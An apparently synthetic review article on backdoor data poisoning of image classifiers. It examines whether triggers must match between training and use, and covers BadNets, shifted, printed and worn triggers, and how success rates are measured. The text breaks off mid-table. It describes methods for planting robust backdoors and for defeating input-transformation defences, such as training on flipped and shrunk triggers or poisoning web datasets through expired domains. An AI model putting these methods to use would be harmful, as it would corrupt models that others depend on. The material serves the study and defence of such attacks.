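# Backdoor data poisoning and the assumption that the trigger is the same in training and in use

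## How a backdoor attack works and what it assumes about the trigger

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. Attackers usually do this through data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the model's training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits or the kinds of traffic sign. For example, a backdoored classifier might read ordinary road signs correctly but report a speed limit when it sees a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it.

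The trigger therefore appears twice, first in the training data and later in an input that the trained model classifies. Most studies take for granted that the trigger is the same both times (the matched-trigger assumption). They also assume, usually without saying so, that only the attacker can set off the backdoor.

### Training, and what poisoned data does to it

A classifier is a function f_θ that takes an image x and returns a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, often millions of numbers. In supervised training, someone supplies n images x_i with their labels y_i, and an algorithm adjusts θ to make a total penalty small:

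minimise over θ: Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here L is the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The formula doesn't specify which features of an image the model should use. If a feature predicts the label in the training data, relying on it lowers the loss, whether it is a white square in the corner or the shape of a bird.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, turned this into an attack whose form later work has mostly kept. Their simplest experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in every clean image. They copied a random fraction of the training images, added the trigger to each copy, and gave it the label that the attacker wanted. Then they added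 the copies to the training set and trained an ordinary network on it.

Suppose an attacker copies an image of a 7, lights one corner pixel, and labels the copy 3, while the original keeps the label 7. The network cannot fit both labels from the pen strokes alone, because the strokes are identical. Only the corner pixel differs, so the network lowers its loss by learning to use it.

The attack worked almost perfectly for all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another that Gu and colleagues tried. On clean test images, the error was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network. On images with the trigger, the model gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. A variant that labelled every digit as the next one up had an average error of 0.56% on triggered images, and its error on clean images (0.48%) was slightly lower than the honest network's (0.50%).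 Gu and colleagues also found filters in the attacked network's first layer that seemed to recognise only the trigger.

They then tested the attack on traffic signs, using 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and pasted digitally onto the signs. The three models classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. As a check, they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

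In that photograph, the attack's first demonstration outside a computer, the trigger was already, strictly speaking, different from the one used in training, a point Gu and colleagues did not dwell on. The training data contained digital squares, scaled to the size of each sign but never tilted to match its angle, while the photograph showed a paper note in daylight. One photograph is very little evidence of how reliably such a trigger works.

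### What the attacker knows and controls

A threat model is a list of what an attacker can see and change. In the threat model of *BadNets*, a user chooses a network's architecture and sends the training job to a trainer, who is the attacker. The user tests the returned model on held-out images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. The trainer may do anything except change the architecture, and may even set the parameters by hand. Gu and colleagues used this freedom in some of the MNIST runs, where they had to change the step size and the batch size before training on the poisoned data would converge.

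Many later studies assume a weaker attacker. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, distinguish a data-poisoning threat model, where the attacker can only change training data, from an outsourced-training one, where the attacker runs the whole training process. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, describe a poison-only attacker who can modify at most a fixed fraction of the training examples and has no control over the victim's architecture, training objective, optimiser or schedule. This attacker has only a substitute model, trained on separate data, for planning the attack.

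An attacker can poison training data without breaking into any system. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes attackers leaving corrupted files on the web for bots to collect, or sending them directly to a service that learns from its users, such as a spam filter.

Experiments on the same named attack can use different threat models. Dunnett and colleagues classify BadNets as data poisoning, although its original attacker was the trainer. They classify BppAttack, which alters an image's colour depth, as an attack on outsourced training. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran BppAttack as pure poisoning by leaving out the part that changes the training process, and the attack then did worse with weak triggers.

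An attacker who controls training can address trigger mismatch directly by training the model to respond to some versions of a trigger and ignore others. A poison-only attacker can only supply examples and hope that the model learns the intended behavior from them when the victim trains it.

Both kinds of attacker must also influence the inputs that the finished model receives. Goldblum and colleagues use this requirement to distinguish backdoors, which stay inactive until the model receives a trigger, from poisoning attacks that require tampering only during training. The attacker might deliver the trigger by uploading a file or placing it on a road sign. Either way, the attacker rarely controls what happens to the trigger before it reaches the model, and it may be captured by a camera, saved in some file format and resized.

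### Wrong labels and right labels

The altered copies in *BadNets* have wrong labels, so anyone looking through the data would see a stop sign labeled as a speed limit. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls this dirty-label poisoning and contrasts it with clean-label poisoning, where every label stays correct. As *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) explains, a clean-label attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to output later.

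Stamping a trigger on those images without changing them further tends to fail. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) explains that if a picture labelled "bird" plainly shows a bird, the model can classify it without the trigger, and so will probably learn little from the trigger. The poisoned pictures were therefore made hard to recognise by their ordinary features, using small computed changes or a generative model, so that learning the trigger would help the model classify them. Even so, *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes clean-label attacks as generally weaker, needing more poisoned images and succeeding less often.

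### The assumption as an equation

Let T_train be the function that turns a clean image into a poisoned training image, and T_test the function that turns a clean image into the triggered image that reaches the model in use. Write t for the target class. With dirty labels, training on the poisoned set amounts to:

minimise over θ: Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i) + Σ L(f_θ(T_train(x_j)), t)

The first sum runs over the clean images and the second over the poisoned ones. The attacker then wants f_θ(T_test(x)) to come out as t for new images x. The standard formulation has one function T and uses it in both places:

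T_train = T_test = T

The training objective does not include T_test, so a model's response to a trigger that differs from the training trigger depends on how the learned rule generalises. Even when the triggers match, the model must generalise to images it has not seen with the trigger. The standard set-up varies the image and holds the trigger fixed.

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, were among the first to make the assumption explicit. They described the usual trigger as static, meaning that it has the same appearance and location in training and testing, and asked whether a trigger that differed from the training one could still activate the backdoor. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that studies usually assume a consistent trigger and commonly believe that a perfect match is best for the attacker. In 2026 Feng and colleagues complained that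 evaluations still largely reuse the exact training trigger, so a high score may reflect little more than memorization of one pattern.

### Four things that "the same trigger" can mean

The equation looks unambiguous, but papers that speak of "the same trigger" do not all mean the same thing.

**The same pixels.** This is the BadNets case: a fixed pattern at a fixed position. Li and colleagues write the stamping step as

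T(x) = (1 − α) ⊗ x + α ⊗ x_trigger

where x_trigger is the pattern, α gives an opacity between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and ⊗ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where α is 1 the pattern replaces the image, and the pixels really are identical each time. Where α is 0.2, as it might be for a faint picture blended over the whole photograph, four fifths of each pixel value still comes from the original image. The final pixels then differ from one photograph to the next, and only the pattern and its opacity stay fixed.

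**The same generating rule.** Some attacks compute a new trigger for every image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second network g, the generator, that takes an image x and outputs a trigger g(x). T_train and T_test are the same function here, but the triggers can differ from image to image. The attack succeeded on 99.54% of test images in MNIST and 99.32% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When Nguyen and Tran stamped one image's trigger onto another image, the model still gave the correct class 95.25% of the time on MNIST and 88.16% of the time on CIFAR-10.

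Backdoors aren't necessarily this selective by nature. Nguyen and Tran's attacker controls training and made this one selective by showing the model, in about a tenth of the training steps, an image with the correct label and a trigger made for a different image. The attack also shows that a trigger can follow the same rule as in training without having the same pixels, and vice versa. A pattern copied exactly from one image to another fails, while a pattern that the model has never seen works if g made it for that image.

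**The same strength.** Two triggers can have the same shape, colour and position but change the image by different amounts. Lin and colleagues define trigger strength, which they call "intensity", as the size of the disturbance the trigger adds. This may depend on the trigger's opacity, its area, the amplitude of a superimposed wave, or how far the trigger warps the image. On MNIST, the stamping formula gives a white trigger pixel over a black corner the value 255 at full opacity and 127.5 at half opacity. If one opacity is used in training and the other in use, T_train and T_test are different functions, even though most people would call them the same trigger. Lin and colleagues measured the consequences over grids of strengths.

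Gu and colleagues described the trigger as a "secret, attacker-chosen property". *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) points out that the literature implicitly assumes only the attacker can use the backdoor. This does not follow from T_train = T_test, since the two triggers can match perfectly even if the secret leaks. Sun and colleagues also found that outsiders who don't know the secret could activate the same backdoor with a quite different pattern, called an alternative trigger.

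An attacker has reasons to want a backdoor to be both reliable and exclusive, but these goals seem to conflict. To keep working when cameras or compression alter the trigger, the backdoor has to respond to many versions of it, yet it should respond to as few as possible to keep others from using it.

### Where a mismatch comes from

The least deliberate source is whatever happens to the input on its way to the model. Li and colleagues note that users may modify images before prediction. Lin and colleagues add lossy compression, downsampling and noise removal, along with lighting, viewing angle and distance where the trigger is a physical object. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, stress this last case, because a photographed trigger may land in a different place in the frame and look different from the training version. If P stands for all this processing,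 then T_test(x) = P(T_train(x)). The attacker aimed for a match and the world got in the way. (If the victim happens to process the training images in exactly the same manner, the match comes back, so what counts is the difference between the two pipelines.)

An attacker may also create a mismatch on purpose, by putting a faint trigger in the training data, where somebody might inspect it, and using a bolder one later. Lin and colleagues consider both this and accidental changes. Feng and colleagues go further and study attackers whose test-time triggers come from a family of patterns, none of which appeared in the poisoned data.

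Finally, someone other than the attacker may use the backdoor. In the threat model of Sun and colleagues, this person has the trained classifier and some test images but neither the training data nor the original trigger. They cannot reproduce T_train except by luck, so if they find a T_test that works, they have learned it from the model without the attacker's help.

Accidental changes to a trigger and an outsider's search for a new one call for different evidence. Testing a trigger after moving it by two pixels gives some evidence about the effect of accidental changes, but very little about what an outsider could find. If an outsider does find a new pattern that works, that doesn't show that the original trigger would still work when captured by a camera.

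### Measuring an attack

Researchers judge an attack mainly by its poisoning rate, the model's clean accuracy and the attack success rate. A made-up case shows how these measures relate. It has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, a poisoning rate of 1%, and 10,000 test images, 1,000 from each class.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker alters 500 of the 50,000 training images. These can come from any class in a dirty-label attack, but in a clean-label attack they must all come from the 5,000 images of the target class. A 1% rate then means altering one in ten of the target-class images, and no clean-label attack on this dataset can exceed 10%. Papers define the rate slightly differently. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, divide the number of poisoned images by the size of the original training set, while Dunnett and colleagues divide it by the number of clean images.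 The difference hardly matters at 1%, but if the attacker replaces 5,000 images, the first method gives 10% and the second gives 11.1%.

Suppose the trained model classifies 9,400 of the 10,000 clean test images correctly, for a clean accuracy of 94%. The attacker wants this to be close to the accuracy of the same network trained on clean data, because a visible drop could reveal the poisoning.

To measure the attack success rate, the experimenter adds the trigger to test images from the nine classes other than the target and counts how many the model assigns to the target class. If it assigns 8,100 of 9,000 images to that class, the rate is 90%.

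The remaining 1,000 images already belonged to the target class, so the model should put them there with or without the trigger. Counting them as successes gives 9,100 out of 10,000, or 91%, which barely changes the result. But if the attack had failed entirely and the model ignored the trigger, leaving these images out would give a success rate of about 0%, apart from ordinary mistakes, while including them would give 10%.

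In general, if the target class makes up a share p of the test set and the attack succeeds on a share s of the other images, the count that includes everything comes to

p + (1 − p) × s

assuming that the model still recognises the target-class images with the trigger on them. However badly the attack does, the figure cannot then fall below p. The MNIST test set has 980 zeros among its 10,000 images. When the target is zero, a success rate of 9.8% means no attack at all.

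Papers differ on which test examples they use to compute the success rate. Li and colleagues, in the 2020 paper on static triggers, and Feng and colleagues use only images whose true class is not the target. Abad and colleagues use a fully poisoned test set, and Sun and colleagues use the test data with the trigger applied. Neither of these last two definitions mentions excluding examples that already belong to the target class.

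Lin and colleagues appear to count every test image, including those already in the target class. Their failed attacks have success rates of 9.8% on MNIST, near 10% on CIFAR-10 and roughly 28% to 30% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that they divide into eight classes. These rates seem to arise because the model ignores the trigger and correctly classifies the images that were already in the target class. At one point they attribute the 10% on CIFAR-10 to random guessing, but that would not explain the CelebA rates, since guessing among eight classes would hit the target only 12.5% of the time.

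A trigger can also cause errors in a model that has no backdoor. In the traffic-sign experiment of Gu and colleagues, the yellow square lowered the average accuracy of the network trained on clean data from 90.0% to 82.0%. Some errors that look like backdoor activation may therefore occur because the trigger interferes with recognition, and only the same test on a clean model can distinguish the two causes.

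For strong attacks, the success rate changes little if it excludes images that already belong to the target class. With zero as the target on MNIST, excluding the zeros lowers a reported 95% to 94.5%, but it lowers a reported 15% to 5.8%. Weak and distorted triggers often produce rates in that lower range, so the choice matters most in experiments where the trigger in use differs from the one in training.

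## Tests that move, alter or photograph the trigger

The most direct way to test the matched-trigger assumption is to train a model on one fixed trigger and then change the trigger at test time. Li and colleagues did this in 2020 by running the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel digital images, using two common types of network, VGG-19 and ResNet-34. The trigger was a 3×3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the training images. When the test images had the same square in the same corner, the attack succeeded 100% of the time.

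Li and colleagues first moved the square without changing its appearance. A shift of two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, cut the success rate to below 50%. They then put the square back in its corner and changed its grey pixels, which had a value of 128 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Darker values cut the success rate sharply, while brighter values did not affect it. The test-time trigger could therefore be much brighter than the training trigger without weakening the attack.

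The test of position was severe because a three-pixel shift moves a three-pixel square completely off the spot it occupied in training, and because the square was in exactly the same place in every poisoned training image. Developers often use data augmentation, which means making small random changes to the training images so that the model learns from more variety. Li and colleagues padded each image by four pixels on every side and cropped a random 32×32 region, which shifts the picture by up to four pixels. But they stamped the trigger on after this step, so its position did not change. With a poison-only attacker, the victim's augmentation would come after the stamping, so it would also move the square and crop it out of some images altogether.

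### Why a shifted trigger sometimes works

Most image classifiers of this period were convolutional networks. Abad and colleagues explain that these networks pass small filters across the image in fixed steps, and pooling layers then condense the results. Because each filter works the same way at every position, a filter that responds to a square in the corner will generally respond to the same square elsewhere. Whether the predicted class changes depends on what the later layers do with a response in a new place.

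A toy example shows how this can go either way. Suppose an image is a single row of eight positions, and a filter outputs 1 where the trigger is and 0 everywhere else. In the poisoned training images the trigger is always at position 7:

0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0

Suppose the training trigger is at position 7 in a row of eight values, 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0. A pooling layer that keeps the larger value from each neighbouring pair turns this row into 0 0 0 1. Moving the trigger one step right, to position 8, gives the same output, so the rest of the network processes it in the same way. Moving it one step left, to position 6, gives 0 0 1 0. If the last layer has a separate weight for each of the four cells, training on the poisoned images will raise the weight for the fourth cell but not the third.

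More pooling would merge those two cells, and a network that averages its responses over the whole image loses most of the information about position. Even such a network can treat a square in the corner differently. Networks usually surround the image with zeros, so a filter can respond to the square and the image's edge together. That combination disappears when the square moves inward.

Augmentation can teach a model to tolerate shifts, but only shifts of the kind and size that it includes, and only if it acts on the trigger. Shifting clean pictures teaches the model to recognize a deer four pixels to the left, but doesn't necessarily teach it to recognize a shifted trigger if the trigger stayed in one place throughout training.

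Li and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction, to see what their networks were responding to. With the trigger in its usual place, the marked pixels were mostly on the trigger. After the researchers shrank the image slightly and moved it, the marked pixels were mostly on the pictured object. The networks seem to have gone back to ordinary classification, with little sign that the displaced trigger still affected them.

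### Flipping and shrinking inputs as a defence

If moving the trigger slightly disables a backdoor, a user can move it without knowing what the trigger is. Li and colleagues proposed transforming every input before the model classifies it, either by flipping it left to right or by shrinking it a few pixels and placing it at a random position inside a black frame of the original size. This requires no clean data or access to the model's parameters, so it would work even with a model the user reaches only through an online service.

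They tested it on BadNets, on a "blended" version of the attack with a square at 20% opacity, and on the clean-label attack that makes target-class images hard to recognise. Flipping lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and shrinking by four pixels lowered it by between 2.5 and 4.3 points. Flipping had no effect on the clean-label attack, whose symmetrical trigger looked the same when flipped.

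They then considered how an attacker could respond. The obvious answer was to train on transformed triggers as well. In the notation of the previous section, the training objective becomes

minimise over θ: Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i) + Σ L(f_θ(R(T(x_j))), t)

where R is a random flip followed by a random shrink of up to four pixels, drawn afresh each time a poisoned image comes up. The table gives the attack success rates on VGG-19, in per cent, for the fixed triggers and the transformed ones.

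| Attack and training trigger | Input unchanged | Input flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, fixed | 100.0 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| BadNets, transformed | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blended, fixed | 100.0 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| Blended, transformed | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Clean-label, fixed | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
| Clean-label, transformed | 86.0 | 86.3 | 97.2 | 90.9 |

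Shrinking the image by two pixels was a weaker defence, perhaps partly because one of the nine ways to place a 30-pixel image in a 32-pixel frame puts the trigger back in its corner.

Training on transformed triggers almost completely defeated the defence, but it lowered the clean-label attack's success rate on unchanged inputs from 95.6% to 86.0%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the number of poisoned images. The attack altered a quarter of the target class, or 2.5% of the training set, which left fewer examples from which to learn a trigger that varies. Even with transformed triggers, the success rate dropped steeply when the user shrank images by more than the four pixels used in training.

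A poison-only attacker, who contributes poisoned images but cannot change the clean ones, could not reproduce these tests exactly, because Li and colleagues also transformed the clean training images. They did this because the black frame might otherwise have become a trigger itself. A poison-only attacker could still shift or flip each poisoned image before contributing it.

Changes that left the trigger in place weakened the attacks far less. On ResNet-34, Li and colleagues added random noise strong enough to cut clean accuracy to 36.4%, and BadNets still succeeded every time. With random changes of up to 40% in hue, contrast, brightness or saturation, all three attacks still succeeded at least 92% of the time. This is compatible with the earlier result on darkened triggers, because the BadNets trigger in these tests was black and white, and a white pixel that loses 40% of its brightness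 still has a value of 153, above the grey of the first experiment.

Attackers have since moved in the direction Li and colleagues described. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* lists later attacks that use triggers of variable size, add simulated physical noise during training, or use collections of triggers to cope with changes of scale, rotation and lighting. *DETOUR* (2026) applies the idea to object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. Its trigger is a mug, which appears in training at many positions and sizes and from several fields of view so that it works anywhere in the picture. *DETOUR* also reports that in the DETR family of detectors, a patch trigger works at positions next to the one where the attacker inserted it.

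Evaluation has changed less. When *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests a detection method against small-patch attacks, it places the patch at a random location but keeps that location for every triggered image in a given attack. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) stamps a 3×3 white square in the bottom right corner of every poisoned training image and uses the same stamp for testing.

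### A larger trigger on photographs of faces

A trigger three pixels wide may be unusually fragile. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) tested a larger one, a patterned square big enough to overlap the mouth in some photographs, on a network that recognises 2,622 people. They used a backdoored network from earlier researchers, who had computed the trigger from an existing network and then retrained that network with poisoned images. This attack requires control over training, so the results may not apply to an attacker who can only poison the training data.

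Pasquini and Böhme altered only the trigger, before blending it into each photograph, while the defence of Li and colleagues transformed the whole image. With an unaltered trigger, the attack succeeded on 89% of 2,622 photographs, one for each person. Moving the trigger or covering part of it reduced the attack's success the most. Shrinking it reduced success much more than enlarging it, and removing its inner or upper left part reduced success more than removing the same number of pixels at random. Changes to sharpness had almost no effect. Higher contrast, greater opacity and a shift towards the centre of the image each made the attack more successful than it was with the exact training trigger.

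For most alterations, the success rate fell steadily as the alteration grew. For shifts, however, it peaked at multiples of eight pixels. Pasquini and Böhme suspected JPEG compression, which divides an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels. But when they left out the final compression step, the success rate mostly changed by no more than one percentage point, which makes at least the simplest version of that explanation less likely. Pooling might produce the same pattern. After a network has halved its grid three times, each cell corresponds to a step of eight pixels, so a shift of eight pixels moves the response by one whole cell.

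Every alteration that brought the success rate below 50% was large enough to see. This backdoor was therefore much more tolerant than the one with the 3×3 square, but the comparison cannot isolate the reason because the studies differ in many ways, including the size of the trigger, the network and the attacker's control over training.

The experiments also show why an attack success rate needs a baseline. When this network misclassified a photograph, it almost always gave the target class, even if the trigger was barely present. Its accuracy on clean photographs was 75%, so roughly a quarter of them would probably count as successful attacks with no trigger at all. Pasquini and Böhme saw a more extreme case in a backdoored network that estimates age. Its attack success rate was just under 85% with the intact trigger and never fell below 40%, even when they covered the trigger completely.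 The original age network was right on only about 55% of clean images, and after poisoning, the network nearly always gave the target class when it was wrong. A 40% success rate with a distorted trigger would therefore not be evidence that the trigger still worked on that network.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats tolerance of small changes as a requirement for any backdoor meant to survive compression and resizing, and concludes that the trigger must be larger than the changes it is supposed to survive. Suppose no change smaller than some size ε alters the model's prediction on a triggered image. If the trigger itself changes the image by less than ε, removing it doesn't alter the prediction either. The model would then assign the clean image to the target class, which contradicts the assumption that it behaves normally without the trigger. The size requirement fits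 the observation in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that making a trigger harder to see often makes it more fragile.

### Printed triggers and worn objects

A camera changes many things at once. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tests rotating light displays in front of road signs and does not involve backdoors. In its tests, the red of a real stop sign differed from the red in the digital simulation because of reflections and variations in white balance, the camera's correction for the colour of the light.

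What a physical trial tests depends on how the attacker made the poisoned images. If the attacker added the trigger digitally, the trial tests whether the backdoor also responds to a real object. If the attacker photographed a real object, the trigger is the same object in training and in the test, but its pixels differ in every photograph, and the model has already learned from some of the variation that cameras introduce.

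Li and colleagues digitally stamped the trigger on CIFAR-10 test images, printed them and photographed the prints from near and far. The network trained on transformed triggers classified every picture they show as a deer, the target class, while the network trained on a fixed trigger classified none of them as a deer. In the 2020 paper they also photographed scenes unlike anything in CIFAR-10, with the same result. They show only a handful of pictures and give no success rates, so the tests demonstrate that the effect can occur but not how often.

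Pasquini and Böhme also used a backdoor learned from digital images, but they compared printed and digital triggers more systematically. They printed their square trigger at several sizes, mounted it on a rigid board with a handle, and asked eight volunteers to hold it next to their faces in front of a webcam. On-screen frames showed the volunteers where to hold it, so that each photograph matched a digital image with the same rotation, size or shift. Printed and digital triggers had similar success rates under the same alterations. The network was generally less confident when the trigger was printed, by an amount that varied between volunteers.

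The largest early trial used photographs for both training and testing. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers, 535 without a trigger and 2,670 with one of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They labelled some of the triggered photographs as the target person, mixed them into the training data, and kept the other triggered photographs for testing. They then adapted three face-recognition networks, already trained on other faces, to this training data.

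At a poisoning rate of 25%, attacks using five of the seven objects as triggers succeeded at least 94% of the time on all three networks. White tape did as well on two networks but reached only 81% on the third, and earrings ranged from 58% to 85%. Wenger and colleagues attributed the earrings' lower success to their position, because the networks relied mainly on features near the middle of the face. When the researchers digitally moved the earring away from the centre and trained new models for each position, the success rate fell. It also fell when they moved the sunglasses (from 99% to 81%) and the bandana (from 98% to 72%) off the face. The trigger moved in both the training and test images, so these tests show where a trigger is easy to learn, but not what happens if someone moves it after training.

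Li and colleagues cite an early version of this study, under a slightly different title, as evidence that existing attacks are vulnerable in physical settings, but Wenger and colleagues conclude that such attacks can be highly successful. Their results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Both groups poisoned a quarter of the training data, so the amount of poison does not explain the difference. But Wenger and colleagues photographed each object under different lighting and against different backgrounds. Their augmentation also flipped all the images, including the poisoned ones, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 10% of their width or height. The trigger therefore varied a great deal in training, while the fixed square used by Li and colleagues did not vary. The trial by Wenger and colleagues was also easy in some respects, because the training and test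 photographs showed the same ten people and the same objects and were taken with the same phone.

In two further experiments, Wenger and colleagues made the trigger differ between training and testing. In one, they poisoned the data by digitally pasting sunglasses or a bandana onto clean photographs, then tested the models on people wearing the real things. At poisoning rates from 0 to 40%, the success rate with real objects closely followed the rate with pasted ones. An attacker would therefore not need to photograph anyone wearing the trigger, at least with objects this large and this close to the centre of the face.

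In the other experiment, the researchers degraded the test photographs with blur, JPEG compression or random noise and left the training data unchanged. The sunglasses and the bandana still activated the backdoor, even when this noticeably lowered the model's accuracy on images without a trigger. With some of the other objects, the attack's success rate fell roughly in step with accuracy.

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) further loosened the match between training and test-time triggers by looking for triggers that already appear in public image collections. For instance, an attacker could relabel every picture of a table with a pencil on it as a chair. The pencils differ from picture to picture, so the training and test-time triggers would share only the kind of object.

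Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, collected 21,238 face photographs of ten volunteers with seven accessories, and 1,500 photographs of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. Their poisoned photographs had correct labels and no visible trigger. To make them, they digitally altered each pixel of ordinary photographs of the target person slightly, so that training on them would push the model in the same direction as training on mislabelled photographs of a second person in sunglasses. At test time, the second person wore real sunglasses.

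The sunglasses trigger worked 85% to 100% of the time for five pairs of people when the strongest of their three methods could change each pixel by up to 16 steps out of 255. Halving that limit reduced the success rate to between 0% and 51% for four of the five pairs. The tennis ball trigger never worked more than 36% of the time, probably because, as Dao and colleagues suggest, a ball next to a cat hides none of the cat's features, while sunglasses cover a person's eyes.

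A more obvious attack, used as a baseline, added correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing the sunglasses. The object was the same in training and testing, but the attack never worked for four of the five pairs. It reached a success rate of 81.5% for the fifth, but for that pair the model made the desired mistake 26% of the time even without poisoned photographs, perhaps because the target person already wore similar glasses. Clean-label poisoning usually has this weakness, and using a real object did not remove it.

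Dao and colleagues also describe accidental activations, in which an object or person the attacker did not choose as a trigger sets off the backdoor. They count this as a limitation of the attack because it could expose the attacker. It is also direct evidence that things other than the attacker's trigger can activate a backdoor.

Researchers running physical trials in 2025 and 2026 have mostly tried to anticipate the mismatch between training and use. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a heart drawn on traffic signs in fluorescent ink, which is invisible except under ultraviolet light. They photographed the glowing heart in different light and from different distances, and generated intermediate versions by computer. To make the poisoned data, they digitally pasted randomly chosen hearts from this collection onto images of signs. They report that the attack works in physical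 tests against object detectors and against models that answer questions about images, and that it keeps working as conditions change. They assume that the attacker has full control of training.

*BadCLIP++* (2026), which attacks models that learn to match images with text, describes a stricter transfer test. The models learned the trigger from digital images only. The experimenters then printed it on stickers, put the stickers on more than ten kinds of object, including fruit, dishes and food packages, and photographed the objects with two phones. They did not edit the photographs or tune the models further. Printing alone altered the trigger's colour saturation, roughened its edges and slightly changed its dimensions. Lin and colleagues also tried physical triggers, using stickers and plastic sheets, in their work on trigger strength.

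Another approach is to pass the training data through the same physical process as the later inputs. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) does this for a classifier that identifies how a radio signal encodes information. The attacker alters the signal before transmission so that the transmitter's amplifier distorts it in a certain way, and these distortions are the trigger both in the training data and in use. When an attacker can arrange this, much of the accidental mismatch disappears, because the physical process has already altered the training trigger.

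### Evidence from deployed systems

Researchers ran all of the blur, noise, compression and resizing tests described above in laboratories, with settings they chose. The tests don't show how much deployed classifiers alter their inputs, so we can't use them to estimate how often a real system would disable a trigger by accident.

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls poisoning a deployed face recognition system "far from feasible", because outsiders often know little about the system and have no authority to change its training data. Models trained on data from the web may be more exposed. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of threats to AI systems, describes an exercise in which researchers examined large datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses were on expired domains that anyone could buy. For ten popular datasets, enough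 of these domains were for sale to carry out a poisoning attack by replacing the images.

Attackers have poisoned the training data of deployed classifiers, but the known cases look different from a backdoor. In *Attacks against machine learning*, a survey of attacks on classifiers such as spam filters, Bursztein (2018) reports seeing model skewing more often than any other kind of poisoning. In model skewing, attackers try to move the boundary between what a classifier accepts and rejects. Securelist, Kaspersky's security research site, gives the example of spam groups that marked large amounts of spam as "not spam" to try to shift Google's filter. In another case, which PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* classes as a real incident, the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many near-identical samples of it to a popular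 virus-sharing platform within a short time.

None of these accounts mentions a trigger or concerns an image classifier. They are too few to show that nobody has planted a backdoor in a deployed image classifier through its training data. A backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so its owner might have no reason to look for a backdoor.

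## Experiments that vary trigger strength in training and in use

Li and colleagues, and Pasquini and Böhme, had found that backdoors respond to triggers brighter or more opaque than the one used in training, but both studies changed the trigger only at test time. Lin and colleagues varied its strength in both training and testing. They trained a separate model at each of several strengths, usually nine, and tested every model at every strength.

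The experiments cover seven attacks. BadNets uses four patches: a white square whose opacity varies, and pictures of a bomb, a flower and a Pokémon whose width varies. Blended lays a faint picture of Hello Kitty or faint noise over the whole image. SIG adds a wave of light and dark. BppAttack reduces the number of colours, Compress saves the image as a low-quality JPEG, WaNet bends the image slightly, and Styled applies one of three photo filters. Counting each patch, overlay and filter separately gives 13 configurations.

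Lin and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They poisoned 10% of the training images in CelebA and 5% in the others. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on every dataset except MNIST, where a much smaller network was enough. For every attack except WaNet, they assumed the attacker could only poison data. Clean accuracy fell by less than 2% at every trigger strength, and it tended to fall slightly more with weaker triggers.

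### Reading the grid

For each configuration and dataset, the results form a grid with one row per trained model and one column per test strength. This table shows the attack success rates, in per cent, from part of the grid for the white square on CIFAR-10.

| Opacity in training | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.4 | Tested at 0.6 | Tested at 0.8 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.29 | 19.51 | 22.90 | 24.89 | 25.89 |
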